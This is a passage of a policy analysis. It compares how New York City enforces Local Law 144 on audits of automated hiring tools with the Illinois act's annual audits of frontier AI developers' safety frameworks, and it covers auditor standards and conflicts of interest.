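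Even a complete and honest set of ratios would not show whether the retailer's tool finds good employees or whether it discriminates by age or disability. If the tool ignored the applications and picked 10% of them at random, its ratios would be close to 1. A tool that rejected everyone over 60, or everyone who mentioned a disability, could also have ratios close to 1 for sex and race, and the law requires no figures for age or disability.

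### The State Comptroller's review

Local Law 144 depends heavily on applicants to notice violations and complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials and examined the procedures of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. They also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

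The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. One company may account for several of these potential violations, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department declined to investigate all of them fully, so the true number of violations is unknown.

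The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could reveal an employer that should have published an audit but didn't, which is probably the more serious failure.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because most complaints made by phone never reach it. If real callers fared as badly as the test callers, they would have made about 20 attempts for every five complaints the department received by phone. Applicants also can't complain unless they know that a tool assessed them, and an employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply will not send them a notice.

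Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record and route complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to consult the city's technology office. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources. It also declined to study why it receives so few complaints.

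WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The new analysts could best help enforce Local Law 144 by looking for employers that have published nothing and using the city's legal powers to ask which tools they use and how much weight they give those tools.

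### What Illinois auditors must report

Illinois asks for a much broader audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles ten matters, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The yearly audit checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains this duty. The auditor's report must include:

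- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people who took part, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
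- the lead auditor's signature

These requirements avoid one weakness of the New York City audits, because a reader can at least learn how the auditor reached the conclusion. The auditor's findings can also have legal consequences under the Illinois Act, whereas a low ratio doesn't violate New York City's Local Law 144. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty in Illinois, so the state's Attorney General can use a report of a material deviation as a starting point for enforcement. However, the maximum penalties are small for companies of this size, as they are in California.

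The audit doesn't cover the Act's section on incident reports, so an auditor isn't required to check whether a developer reported an incident on time. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The Act defines these incidents about as narrowly as California does, so most near misses don't count. The developer's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor might still discover a late report, but only if the developer had written the 72-hour deadline into the framework.

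Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that they specify in writing. The Act sets no later start date for these summaries or for incident reports, so both duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits.

The Act is weaker on deadlines for the audit itself. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act doesn't say when the auditor must finish, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 could arguably comply even if the public saw nothing until the middle of 2029. The duty to follow a framework begins in January 2028, so an auditor who started that month could judge the design of the developer's controls but not how well they had worked over time,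 unless the developer had already been following its framework.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove material and may restrict note-taking, which would weaken the auditor's working papers. The Act sets a long retention period for the full report but none for those papers or for the developer's logs. In 2033, the report could therefore still be available without the evidence for its findings.

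The state may not see the full report either. The developer sends it the redacted copy, and the Act's right of access on request also allows redactions. By contrast, regulators receive the complete report under the EU's Digital Services Act. An Illinois developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, but an official who can't read the hidden passage has little basis for disagreeing. But the Illinois Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

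### A framework the developer writes

The Illinois audit has no fixed metric that could become outdated, but the developer writes many of the audit criteria. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to allow four weeks of outside testing before every release, but allows only three for one release. Another promises "appropriate" outside testing and gives its testers two days. An auditor would find that the first developer deviated from its framework, while the second may have complied fully. The same problem arose in audits under the Digital Services Act when platforms set their own time limits.

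Penalising developers that break their own promises also encourages them to promise less. The Act limits this by requiring the framework to address all ten matters, so a developer can't leave out internal use. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so one that cut its testing period from four weeks to two days would have to do so publicly. But a developer whose framework was vague from the start could make the same cut without changing the wording, and the Act sets no minimum standard for the framework's quality.

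The auditor's assessment of internal controls is the best place to raise this. The assessment has to be detailed, and nothing in the Act stops an auditor from writing that a control worked as the framework describes but would not prevent the harm it targets. But the Act does not clearly require auditors to address this, so a cautious auditor who wants to keep the client could describe the controls at length without saying whether they are adequate.

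The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer's models are likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the question that matters most to the public. That may be wise for now, since METR, even with access to unpublished material from Anthropic, could not confidently rule out a higher risk than the company reported. But readers could easily mistake "substantially complied" for "safe", so the published summary should state the difference near the top.

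### Finding auditors and setting their standards

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but auditors of frontier AI have barely begun to develop them. The Act doesn't specify an assurance level, so an auditor could conclude that the developer had substantially complied after either a light check or a thorough one. A careful reader would see the difference only in the description of methods.

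Under the Act, an auditor must show competence and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor can't own shares in the developer, and payment can't depend on the results. No rule covers whether someone who worked for the developer last year, or is discussing a job there, may join the audit team, although the report must disclose that person's conflict of interest. The developer can also replace an auditor after a critical report without explaining why.

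In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which addresses standards for auditors' work, and AB 1405, which addresses their registration. A register lets clients and regulators see who offers audits, which makes a standard for acceptable work easier to enforce. Without that standard, the register could list careless firms beside thorough ones.

The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to register or name a particular standard, but California's approach could still influence audits there. If most auditors of frontier developers adopt the same standard, an Illinois auditor who ignores it will find it harder to argue that the work followed generally accepted practice. The ASSURE bill, introduced in December 2026, is only a proposal.

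Federal rules could eventually replace much of this. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting, though Illinois's own audit doesn't have to cover incident reports.
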